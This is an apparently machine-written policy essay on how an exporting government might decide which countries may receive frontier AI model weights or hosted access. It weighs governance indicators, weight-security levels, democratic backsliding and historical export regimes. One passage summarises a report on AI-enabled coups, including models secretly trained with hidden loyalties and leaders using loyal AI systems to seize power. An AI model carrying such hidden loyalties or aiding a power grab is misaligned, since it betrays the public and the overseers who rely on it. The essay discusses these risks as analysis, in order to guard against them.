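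### Singapore comes first and India 102nd

The table compares estimates on the older scale with the way the United States treated buyers of advanced chips in late 2026.

| Place | Regulatory Quality | World rank | US licence for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2.35 | 1 | Needed, with exceptions, because of diversion risk |
| Macau | 1.92 | 5 | Needed |
| Switzerland | 1.74 | 8 | Generally not needed |
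| UAE | 1.07 | 38 | Needed by most buyers |
| India | −0.07 | 102 | Generally not needed |

The figures come from HistorySaid's *India* and its companion page on the UAE, which republish the Bank's estimates. HistorySaid labels them 2025, although the Bank's December 2025 dataset ended with 2024. With a margin of 0.31, the ranges for Singapore and Switzerland just overlap, and the Bank advises against treating such a difference as significant. India's range is well below the others.

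Macau ranks above Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States for quality of regulation, yet the 2025 diffusion rule put it in the bottom tier with the arms-embargoed countries. Both judgements may be right, because a company can find Macau an easy place to do business while American officials worry about it because it is part of China.

HistorySaid's *United Arab Emirates Regulatory Quality 2020s* shows the UAE's score staying between 1.01 and 1.07 throughout the decade. In the same years, the United States imposed licence requirements on chips for the UAE, approved large sales to G42 and then moved the country into the same group as Canada. The quality of Emirati business regulation therefore does not explain these changes in US policy.

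The reason is the content of the questions behind the score, which the World Bank's *Regulatory Quality (RQ)* lists. They cover matters such as price controls, tariffs, red tape, taxes and whether foreign investors are free to take their money out of the country. For some poorer countries, one source rates access to rural financial services. None of the questions is about computer security, foreign spies, export controls or AI.

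A few of the measures behind a country's regulatory quality score could count against a careful recipient. The World Bank uses surveys of managers about how much time they spend dealing with regulations and whether customs and trade rules are an obstacle. If customs officers began opening more crates of servers, their country's score might fall. A duty to report AI incidents could have the same effect.

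Some of the material is relevant. Protection of intellectual property should discourage employees from selling trade secrets, and one source rates how well officials enforce regulations in general. But the Bank averages these answers with answers about tariffs and taxes, so an official would learn more by looking at the relevant ones separately.

The World Bank's *Usage Advisory* warns against relying too heavily on the numbers. It describes them as tools for research and policy analysis, not as definitive criteria for credit ratings or other critical financial decisions, and adds that perceptions may lag behind real reforms. Governments still use the numbers to choose recipients. For example, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, includes the indicator in its country scorecards, as described in its *Regulatory Quality Indicator*. If the agency makes a mistaken grant, it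 wastes money but can stop the next payment, whereas it could not get back model weights once they were sent.

### Do the indicators measure what their names suggest?

Thomas (2009), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, asked whether the indicators have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Without it, Thomas argued, policymakers may be using "wrong data, rather than poor data". To have construct validity, an indicator needs a clear definition grounded in theory. It should also correlate with things that are related to it in theory, and not with things that are unrelated.

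Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), who created the indicators, rejected the test in *Response to “What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?”* and dismissed the objections to their definitions as quibbles. They also argued that data chosen to fit a theory can never be used to test it. As a joke, they imagined a theory that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt. Their corruption indicator has a correlation of −0.06 with alphabetical order, while the Bank's three-letter country codes have a correlation of 0.85, so by Thomas's standard the codes would be the better measure of corruption. They added that Thomas could have run the correlation tests on their published data but had not.

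The joke is a fair criticism of a researcher who picks data to support a theory. An export official, however, wants to predict events such as smuggling or theft, and she could check whether a score predicts them without committing to any theory of governance. Kaufmann and colleagues defend the indicators as research tools, but their defence gives her no reason to think that Regulatory Quality would pass such a check.

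Langbein and Knack (2010) made a different criticism in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*. Using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden causes behind many related measurements, they found that all six indicators appear to measure the same broad concept. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010) began their reply by distinguishing correlation from causation. Two of the indicators could rise together because one kind of good government helps to produce another, rather than because they measure the same concept. Impartial courts, for example, may improve regulation.

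The evidence is compatible with either explanation, and the 2025 revision makes them harder to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues note that the Bank now assigns some questions to two indicators, which automatically increases the correlation between them. They also found that leaving out any one source barely changes the results. This suggests that the calculation is robust, but it doesn't show that the sources measure six different things. An official who has seen a country's score for rule of law probably learns little more from its Regulatory Quality score, and shouldn't count the two as independent evidence.

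If she had to use one of the six to judge the risk of theft or diversion, she would do better to use control of corruption. The Cato Institute's *2022 Arms Sales Risk Index*, which rates countries as buyers of American weapons, counts corruption as a risk because it makes theft and sale to unintended customers more likely. The index covers instability and human rights separately.

### Export-control enforcement

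The Institute for Science and International Security, a US non-profit that works mainly against the spread of nuclear weapons, publishes a more direct measure. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), the fourth in its series, ranks national controls on strategic trade, meaning trade in weapons and the goods used to make them. It applies 104 indicators in five areas to 200 countries and territories, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso.

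- **International commitment** to agreements on strategic trade
- **Legislation** that controls such trade
- **Monitoring and detection** of strategic trade
- **Proliferation financing**, or the ability to stop payments for weapons programmes
- **Enforcement**

BusinessWorld's *Philippines rises to 48th in Peddling Peril Index* reports that the Philippines came 48th with 807 of 1,300 points, or 62%. A country can therefore rank in the top quarter of the world while missing more than a third of the points. If an exporter required two-thirds of the points, at most 47 countries could qualify. A high rank may reflect other countries' low scores more than the strength of a country's own controls.

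The total also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A government can sign treaties and pass a good export law fairly easily, but training investigators takes years. An exporter should look at the enforcement and detection scores before the overall rank.

Strong controls can still fail when somebody tries hard enough to defeat them. *A Strategic Challenge* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) describes how Russia's invasion of Ukraine strained trade controls around the world, including in countries with strong systems. Governments suddenly had to control many goods they had not expected to, and Russia was determined to get them. Frontier models could cause a similar shock. Even wealthy countries with experienced officials miss some shipments, as they did when companies sent controlled equipment from Germany and South Korea to Chinese customers.

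The index also concerns goods more than files. When someone copies weights over the internet, there is no shipment for customs officers to inspect. Financial investigation is more useful here, because tracing a front company's payments may expose it even if it passes every test of nationality, location and ownership.

### Protection of the weights

The standard framework for judging how well an operator protects weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The report covers 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Nevo and his co-authors estimate which attackers could carry out each one, and define five security levels by the strongest attacker a system should usually withstand.

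| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A system at level 3 might resist a criminal gang but still lose its weights to a major intelligence service. An exporter worried about theft by China or Russia therefore needs at least level 4, and probably level 5 for the best models. The 2025 rule's conditions included some of the same protections, such as guard patrols and limits on outgoing data.

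Developers do not say publicly which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that some still store weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, though this is likely to become less common. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach the top level, which would be unnecessary if American companies were already there. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first revision of the requirements for data centres at that level. An American exporter that required level 5 of a foreign operator would therefore be demanding a level that American developers may not have reached.

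Know-how may be even harder to keep secret than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques that improve AI systems. Unlike weights, these techniques are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. A recipient that trains its own model with an American partner needs far more of these secrets than one that only runs a finished model, so its staff need stricter vetting.

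Each extra holder also adds risk, so even a recipient that looks safe on its own may raise the total risk too far. Suppose ten operators hold the same model and each has a 2% chance of losing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses it is 18% in the first year and 64% over five years.

The five security levels, like the storage conditions in the 2025 rule, are less helpful when the host government is the threat. If that government runs the data centre, good security may mainly keep out the exporter's inspectors.

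### Oversight of the people who use the model

A recipient state also has to deal with residents who use a model for fraud or cyberattacks, and with officials who misuse it. For this it needs an authority that can give orders to companies, ideally one that ministers cannot overrule. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes. The order worked because OpenAI ran the service and wanted Italian customers. A regulator has much less power over someone who has copied the weights and runs them in secret.

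Courts matter most when the state itself breaks the law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled, in a case brought by a resident, that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police accepted the judgment. A case like this is better evidence that the law restrains a government than a privacy law that nobody has used against it.

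Incident reports help officials notice patterns that a single company would miss, but the number of reports is easy to misread. A country with 200 reported incidents may have more accidents than a country with none, or just a better reporting system. Instead of counting reports, an exporter could check whether the regulator investigated a few known incidents and what it changed in response.

Few countries have a public body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that can test a frontier model. Most governments would struggle to get the specialists and the access to models that such a body needs. A small country could reasonably rely on a partner's tests, but it would still need its own staff to judge how a model might affect local hospitals or banks.

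### A weak democracy and a capable autocracy

Two hypothetical countries each want a local organisation to hold the weights of a frontier model. One is a democracy with fair elections, independent courts and a free press, but it has only a handful of export inspectors, badly paid police and no agency with AI expertise. The other is an autocracy whose citizens can't vote out their rulers, but it has excellent customs officers, strict staff vetting and a large cybersecurity agency.

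| Harm | Democracy with weak enforcement | Autocracy with strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A local firm passes the weights to a forbidden buyer | Likelier, because inspectors may miss it | Less likely, unless the rulers approve |
| Criminals or foreign spies steal the weights | Likelier | Less likely |
| Residents use the model for fraud or cyberattacks | Likelier | Less likely at home, though the state may tolerate attacks on foreigners |
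| Police use the model against dissidents | Less likely, because courts and journalists can expose it | Likelier |
| The government secretly breaks its promises to the exporter | Less likely to remain secret | Likelier |

Neither state is safer in every respect, so the exporter has to decide which harms matter most. Suppose, with invented figures, that over five years the democracy has an 8% chance of leaking the weights and a 1% chance of using the model for repression. For the autocracy, the chances are 2% and 30%. If a leak is x times as bad as repression, the expected harm is 0.08x + 0.01 for the democracy and 0.02x + 0.30 for the autocracy. The two are equal when x is about 4.8, and above that the democracy is the riskier recipient.

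An official should prefer the autocracy if they think a leak would be ten times as bad as the other harm, but strongly prefer the democracy if they think the two harms are equally bad. Better data could correct the percentages, but choosing x is a moral judgement about whose safety counts, which officials can't derive from a governance indicator.

However, the exporter can do more about the democracy's weaknesses than the autocracy's. It can insist on an experienced operator, pay for security tests and help train inspectors. It can also offer hosted access, so that no weights are stored in the country for local thieves to steal. An exporter cannot give an autocracy independent judges, and even with hosted access, the autocracy's security services could send their queries through an ordinary-looking company.

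The skills that make an autocracy good at regulation also make it better at repression. Customs officers who can trace a crate of chips can find smuggled satellite phones. Investigators who can expose a front company can discover who gives money to the opposition, and a regulator that collects users' conversations to study AI incidents can hand them to the secret police. Adding points for enforcement to points for civil liberties would be a mistake, because a government could hire more investigators, use them against journalists, and still raise its total score.

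## What happens when a trusted country becomes less democratic?

Democracy scores and governance indicators describe a country at one moment, but later governments inherit any model weights it holds and may ignore the promises that came with them. An exporter therefore has to consider democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens elections, courts, the press or civil liberties.

### How elected leaders weaken a democracy

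Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer since the Cold War, while subtler methods have spread. In a promissory coup, officers remove a government in the name of democracy and promise elections later. In strategic manipulation, a government tilts an election long before polling day, for example by harassing its opponents or keeping them off television. In executive aggrandizement, elected leaders remove the checks on their own power one at a time, often through lawful votes.

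Executive aggrandizement is the hardest of these for an exporter to respond to, because each step can look ordinary. In 2011 Hungary's government lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Plenty of democracies retire judges in their sixties, but the change let the government replace many senior judges at once. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied 16 countries in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and emphasise polarisation, rulers' control of the legislature, and the slow pace of abuses. They argue that the slow pace divides and disorients the opposition, and it could disorient foreign export officials too.

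Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic. They count a country if its score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has changed by more than 0.1 through a series of smaller yearly changes. Of the 44 countries in decline, 28 were democracies at the start, and 15 of those are now autocracies. Media censorship has worsened in 32 of the 44 and repression of civil society groups in 30, but only about half have undermined their elections. An exporter that watches only elections will therefore miss many cases or notice them late.

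Two of the 18 partners in the top tier of the 2025 diffusion rule, Italy and the United Kingdom, are new to the list of countries in decline. Both are still democracies, and the British decline is largely in freedom of expression and the media. South Korea, another top-tier partner, has just left the list. The United States, which V-Dem has downgraded from a liberal democracy to an electoral one, has joined it.

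### Hungary's decline and its 2026 election

Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán became prime minister in 2010 with about 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament. His government removed checks on its power, interfered with elections and restricted the press. By V-Dem's measure, Hungary became an electoral autocracy in 2018. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the largest drop of any decline now under way.

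The US country groups did not change as Hungary became less democratic. An exporter using V-Dem's regime types would have reacted in 2018, eight years after the decline began. If it had given Hungary a model's weights in 2009, Orbán's government would have had them throughout the decline.

On 12 April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) reports that, with 98.9% of votes counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats. *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reports that Orbán conceded and Magyar promised sweeping reforms. The result shows that an electoral autocracy can still hold an election its ruler loses, and that a permanent ban on Hungary would have punished the voters who removed him.

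Treating Hungary as a liberal democracy again would be premature. Tisza's majority, like Orbán's in 2010, is large enough to change the constitution without the opposition's votes. Magyar can use it to restore the courts' independence or to put his own supporters in charge of them. Polish voters also replaced a backsliding government, in 2023. Nord and colleagues report quick improvements there, but the new government has struggled to undo some of its predecessor's changes, and Poland still scores below its 2015 level. In Zambia, a new president restored democracy after the 2021 election, but his government then began to undermine it.

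V-Dem will classify Hungary as an autocracy until its next edition, whatever Magyar does. An exporter that relied only on V-Dem's scores would have been slow to suspend Hungary and would now be slow to readmit it.

### How often should an exporter expect backsliding?

Suppose each trusted country has a 2% chance of starting to backslide seriously in any given year. The chance that one country avoids it for ten years is 0.98 to the power of 10, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that it backslides. The chance that all 18 partners avoid it for ten years, a total of 180 country-years, is 0.98 to the power of 180, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one case is 97%. On average, 3.3 of the 18 would backslide.

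This calculation assumes that every country faces the same risk, that the risk stays constant, and that one country's fate doesn't affect another's. The last assumption is doubtful because backsliding comes in waves. If all 18 countries always backslid together, the chance of at least one case would be only 18%, but the exporter would lose all its trusted partners at once if it happened. The true chance of at least one case probably lies between 18% and 97%.

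The 2% is a reasonable guess for democracies in general. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) found 96 episodes of backsliding in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Its statistical analysis covers 3,759 country-years of democracy, which implies a rate of about 2.6% a year. That is slightly too low, because 330 of those years fall within episodes already under way. A more recent policy brief by the V-Dem Institute reports that 54% of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994, which is the share that a constant risk of 2% a year would produce over 30 years.

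However, an average for all democracies is probably too pessimistic for rich, long-established ones. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used historical data to estimate each country's risk from characteristics such as income, economic growth and years of democracy. Apart from cases of foreign occupation, no democracy in his data had failed after more than 52 years or with an income per person above about $26,000, Hungary's level in 2018. His estimates for a country like the United States are far below 2%, as the table shows.

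| Event | Yearly chance | One country, ten years | At least one of 18, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, old democracy becomes an autocracy (V-Dem) | 0.07% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Rich, old democracy is no longer "Free" (Freedom House) | 0.6% | 6% | 66% |
| Average democracy starts to backslide, from the record since 1994 | 2% | 18% | 97% |
| Average democracy starts to backslide, from the record since 1900 | 2.6% | 23% | 99% |

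The first two rows describe more serious events than the last two, which partly explains the gap. Treisman's predictions also depend heavily on which variables he includes. By V-Dem's measure, there were 40 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018. A model based only on income and the state's administrative capacity predicted 19. Adding economic growth and signs of democratic fragility raised the prediction to 46.

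Treisman's results make a complete collapse in Canada or Norway look very unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller decline that would still matter to an exporter. The United States had such a decline in 2025. V-Dem's records since 1789 contain only 35 larger one-year drops on the Liberal Democracy Index, and five of the six since 2000 followed military coups. Yet the United States remained a democracy, so Treisman's estimate for a full breakdown could still be right.

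Researchers also disagree about what usually happens once backsliding has begun. In Boese and colleagues' data, 65 of the 84 episodes with a known outcome ended in autocracy, but *Why Democracies Survive*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, concludes that democracies that backslide have more often survived than broken down. Different definitions of backsliding may explain part of the disagreement, since a study that counts small declines will include more countries that recover. An exporter can expect some backsliding partners to recover, but shouldn't assume that any particular one will.

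### The difference between weights and hosted access

An exporter that grants hosted access only has to judge the government now in power, but one that hands over weights has to judge every government that will hold them while they are still useful. Suppose, as before, that an exporter accepts at most a 1% chance that a holder of weights is unsafe, and that backsliding makes a holder unsafe. If the risk of backsliding is 2% a year, even a recipient that is certain to be safe at first exceeds the limit after about six months. At Treisman's estimate of 0.07% a year, that takes about 14 years. Whether an old, rich democracy can be trusted with weights may therefore depend on which estimate the exporter believes.

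The weights also become less valuable as better models appear, but this reduces the risk of military use more than the risk of repression. A model that can find unknown software flaws today may be of little military use in three years, when defenders have fixed those flaws and rivals have stronger models. A model used to read citizens' messages would stay useful for much longer, because the people writing them don't improve their defences in the same way.

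A crisis can also develop faster than anyone can review a country's status. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Legislators got past soldiers and police and voted it down within hours. A provider could in principle have suspended a hosted model that night, but nobody abroad could have stopped the army from using any weights it already held.

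### Five ways to limit the damage

The exporter could set an expiry date on access. The recipient would then have to apply for renewal, and officials could let access lapse without publicly accusing a friendly government of anything. This works for hosted access and for chips, which customers must eventually replace. It works less well for weights, because the exporter has to rely on the recipient's promise to delete the file.

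Periodic review can miss a slow decline, which suits a patient leader. Suppose a country's democracy score falls by 0.03 a year from 0.80, and each score has a typical error of 0.05. An official who compares each score with the previous year's will never see a drop larger than that error, although the country will have lost 0.15 after five years. The official should instead compare the latest score with the one the country had when it was admitted. Nord and colleagues use a similar method that adds up small changes, and they have now identified Cambodia, where ten years of marginal declines added up to a substantial one.

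Under **graduated access**, a country might begin with hosted access for hospitals and businesses, then host a data centre run by the exporter's own companies, and receive weights only after years of good conduct. The risk is that it becomes less democratic soon after receiving them. Hungary joined NATO in 1999 and the European Union in 2004, and was still a liberal democracy in 2010. With that record, it could have qualified for weights just as Orbán took office.

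Giving a country only hosted access avoids the problem of recovering weights, but it leaves the country dependent on a foreign company for services it may come to need every day. The provider must also notice misuse, which may be difficult if the government insists on keeping its queries secret.

Under **suspension on stated triggers**, the exporter would list in advance the acts that would lead it to suspend a recipient's access. Good triggers are events that outsiders can verify, such as postponing a national election without legal grounds, defying the highest court, or using the model to spy on journalists. They should include attacks on the press, since these are common in countries that backslide. A government could still avoid the listed acts and do something equally harmful, so the exporter would also need some discretion.

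### Turkey and the F-35

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in July 2019, after Turkey began receiving S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. American officials feared that the system would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. They had warned Turkey beforehand, so the removal was close to a suspension under a condition stated in advance.

Withholding the new jets worked mainly because they were not yet in Turkey. The manufacturer had formally handed over the first ones, but they remained in the United States, where Turkish pilots were training. The Pentagon kept the jets there and sent the pilots home. Turkey's older American F-16s stayed in Turkey.

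Removing Turkey was still expensive. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the F-35, and the Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million on moving the work elsewhere. The suspension protected the technology but did not change the government's behaviour. Turkey, which had invested over $1 billion in the programme, kept the Russian missiles and continued to develop its own fighter.

Washington's reason for expelling Turkey from the programme also had nothing to do with democracy. Treisman dates Turkey's democratic breakdown to 2014, and the government dismissed or suspended more than 100,000 public employees after a failed coup in 2016, but neither led to expulsion. A state that acts against a partner only when the partner helps its rival will not protect the partner's citizens, even if its rules allow it to.

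Weights would be harder to control than aircraft. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government inherited dozens of American F-14 fighters. The United States stopped supplying spare parts, which grounded many of them, though Iran kept some flying for decades. Weights don't wear out, and a government that holds them can replace broken chips with any others that run the model.

### Pegasus in the European Union

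Pegasus is spyware that gives its operator access to the messages, microphone and camera of a target's phone. The Israeli company NSO Group sells it to governments, officially for use against terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry must approve each export. NSO told a European Parliament inquiry that it had sold Pegasus in 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts with two of them, which it did not name.

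Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had repeatedly hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he ran the 2019 election campaign of Poland's main opposition party. In 2024 a new Polish government reported that the authorities had used Pegasus spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some may have been legitimate suspects. Hungarian journalists also found Pegasus on their phones, and a senior legislator in Orbán's party admitted that the interior ministry had bought it. Spain's intelligence service acknowledged spying, with a judge's approval, on 18 people linked to the Catalan independence movement.

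A rule based on regime type would have worked badly here. Hungary became an autocracy in 2018, but Poland remained a democracy throughout, and V-Dem still classes Spain as a liberal democracy. The Spanish operation may have been lawful, but it shows that an exporter can't assume a liberal democracy will leave its political opponents' phones alone.

NSO could end a contract with a customer that misused its spyware, but by then the customer had already read its targets' messages. The public learned of the abuses largely from journalists and outside researchers, not from the company or the Israeli officials who licensed the exports. NSO says it cannot ordinarily see whom its customers target. A company that hosts an AI model can see much more of what its customers do. To use that advantage, it would have to refuse any security agency that demanded a service nobody outside the agency could audit,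 and the agencies most likely to misuse a model would probably demand one.

### The unreliable supplier

Access is less valuable to the recipient if the exporter can revoke it. A hospital that builds its work around a foreign model has to consider what happens if its government and the exporter's fall out. In June 2026, customers learned that the US government could make a frontier model unavailable overnight, even in allied countries.

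Arms buyers already consider whether a supplier might become unreliable. In March 2025, after the United States had suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, Portugal's defence minister said that any decision to buy the F-35 had to take American unpredictability into account. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch", but if the United States controls the software updates and spare parts, it could restrict a buyer's use of the aircraft without one.

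If buyers respond by choosing Chinese models, or open-weight models they can run themselves, the exporter loses the power it wanted to keep. It may also be less able to see how the country uses AI. The threat of suspension works best when the recipient has no good alternative, and each use of the threat gives other recipients a reason to find one.

This is a good argument against sudden or unexplained suspensions, but a weaker one against narrow suspensions with published triggers, because a buyer can plan around a known rule and check whether the exporter follows it. The exporter could cut off a security service at once but give hospitals a year's notice, or let them keep the older model they already use. It could also allow appeals to a body it doesn't control. Buyers might believe these promises because they would limit the exporter's freedom of action.

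Some governments will still want their own weights, which is reasonable for a stable democracy such as Portugal. Just as the United States may fear what a later Portuguese government might do, Portugal may fear what a later American government might do.

### When the exporter itself backslides

Most export rules assume that the exporting government is fit to judge others. According to the V-Dem steering committee, the United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell about three times as much as any other country's in 2025. The measure of how far Congress restrains the president fell by a third. Elections hardly changed, and Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, likewise says the country kept free and fair elections while its checks and balances weakened. If a foreign country's scores had dropped this much, an exporter applying the earlier triggers would at least have opened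 a review.

Nobody is in a position to open a review of the United States. The leading American developers keep most of their weights and staff under US jurisdiction, so a foreign panel could criticise the US government but not cut off its access to the weights. Allies could withhold supplies that American AI depends on, such as Dutch chip-making machines, but doing so would hurt them too and might provoke retaliation.

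*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains why this gap could be dangerous. It argues that the people most likely to seize power with AI are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could do so even in an established democracy. The argument concerns future systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

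They identify three sources of risk. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader, which Amodei also fears. Someone could secretly train a model to serve their interests while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that would let them overpower the rest of the country.

If Davidson and colleagues are right, historical rates of backsliding understate the future risk. Treisman's low estimates come from a time when anyone seizing power needed thousands of people to cooperate, and a rich, educated population was hard to control. AI could remove some of that protection. Treisman's data can't show whether it will, and neither can Davidson and colleagues, because their argument depends on a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do.

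A rule that restricts only foreigners does nothing about the first two risks and may increase the third. It keeps the strongest models in a few companies in one country, where one government can pressure them all. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders, closer oversight of the companies, audits for secret loyalties, and principles for how governments use AI. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

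A model can be shared without handing out copies of its weights, each of which could be stolen. Congress, the courts and independent auditors could use the same models as the president's staff through a hosted service, on terms that the president cannot change. This would help them detect or resist an abuse of power, though a government willing to break the law could order the provider to cut them off.

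A stronger safeguard would be for a second democracy to hold a copy of the weights. If the United States revoked access or became untrustworthy, that country could keep its own services running and examine the model for secret loyalties. But if the second country became less democratic first, its copy would be outside American control. The two countries would have to decide which danger they feared more, and neither could judge its own reliability impartially.

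Recipients have the same interest in audits. A foreign ministry that uses an American model to draft its negotiating positions is trusting the developer, and any government that can compel the developer, as much as they are trusting the ministry. The ministry could reasonably ask for outside tests of the model and a say in the rules on suspension. A US administration that wants the right to inspect data centres in Abu Dhabi or Singapore will find it awkward to justify refusing all inspections in Virginia.

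## How well have earlier systems for sorting countries worked?

Governments decided which foreign countries to trust long before frontier models existed. Western allies did this for technology during the Cold War, and other groups still do it for nuclear materials, banking and personal data. Some of these systems have relied on political judgement and others on published criteria. All have had to respond when a country changed.

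### CoCom and the exception for China

The United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) around 1950 to keep strategic technology from communist countries. It had 17 members by the end of the 1980s, including Japan and Turkey. The members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any one of them could block an exception for a particular sale.

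CoCom embargoed countries for being Communist, but decided how strict to be with each one on strategic grounds. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) traces the changes through government archives. During the Korean War, CoCom adopted tougher rules for China than for the Soviet Union. It dropped the difference in 1957, then introduced another in 1969, covering 42 items, to hinder Chinese nuclear tests. By March 1975, the stricter rules for China applied only to computers.

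Individual sales could take years. In May 1975 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American company, applied to sell China a Cyber 172 computer for oil exploration. US officials wanted safeguards against military use, but China refused on-site inspections. The company eventually offered to station a technician there for 18 months, with only limited access to the machine. The US government approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer reached China in September 1979.

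The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed the general policy much faster. In March 1980 the United States proposed that CoCom favour China over the Soviet Union, and the members broadly agreed within about two months. Gong reports that in 1982 Washington and Tokyo agreed to approve two computers advanced enough to help with nuclear development.

China was still a one-party state, but it had become a useful opponent of Moscow. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States opposed relaxing export controls further, but China kept the preference it already had. In a note held by Britain's foreign ministry (FCO, 1992), an official objects to an American plan to end that preference by treating the former Soviet republics better. The official calls the plan political rather than strategic, and also mentions Britain's interest in easier trade for Hong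 Kong.

CoCom eased its rules for the Soviet Union in 1991, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. The Soviets still could not buy some of the most advanced computers and fibre-optic systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*.

Some of CoCom's worst leaks came from its own members. Gong describes how France used a Swiss subsidiary in 1972 to sell China an instrument for tracking missiles. A 1988 press report, reprinted by Tech Insider as *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, recounts how subsidiaries of Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union machines that made its nuclear submarines harder to detect. Japan and Norway were both democracies and US allies.

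CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia. To join, a country must have effective export controls and follow certain policies against the spread of weapons, and every member must agree to admit it. Each of the 42 members decides on its own export licences, so none can veto another's sales.

Wassenaar's members must also all agree before a new item is added to the common control list. After invading Ukraine, another member, Russia blocked proposals in 2022 and 2023 to control technologies such as quantum computers, and several members passed national controls instead. The members examined Russia before admitting it but have no practical way to demote it now, because that would need Russia's consent.

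### India and the nuclear suppliers

In 1974 India, a democracy, broke its suppliers' trust by testing a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common rules.

Since 1992 those rules have included a clear test. Any country that wants to import reactors or fuel must open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors, unless it is one of the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had not signed the treaty and had nuclear weapons, so it failed the test.

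In September 2008 the group's 45 members exempted India by consensus. The United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, had sought this since 2005. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that objected, and a meeting in August ended without agreement. They agreed about two weeks later, under heavy American pressure and after India repeated its promise not to test weapons.

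India had also agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and to follow the group's export rules. Supporters of the exemption pointed out that India had not passed nuclear technology to other countries. They were judging India by its record on diversion and its value as a partner, although the published test was based on inspections.

The exemption has had mixed results. More Indian reactors are now under inspection, and India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. But importing uranium for power stations leaves more of India's own uranium available for bombs. Outside estimates put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads around the time of the exemption and about 180 in 2025, though nobody can say how much of the growth the exemption caused.

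The exemption also encouraged other countries to ask for special treatment. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption and did not get one, but China kept supplying it with reactors, which the United States considered a breach of the rules. India later applied to join the group, and China has opposed its admission. When the members made the exception, they had not agreed on what another country would have to do to qualify for one.

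### The financial grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, assesses whether countries can stop money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It checks a country's laws against 40 recommendations and separately uses 11 desired outcomes to judge whether those laws work in practice. Its members make decisions at a plenary held three times a year.

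FATF publishes two lists. A country on the grey list has serious weaknesses but has promised to fix them by agreed dates. The blacklist is for the most serious cases, and National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that it contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. In February 2026 the grey list had 22 members, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). They included Kenya and Vietnam, but also Monaco and Bulgaria, an EU member.

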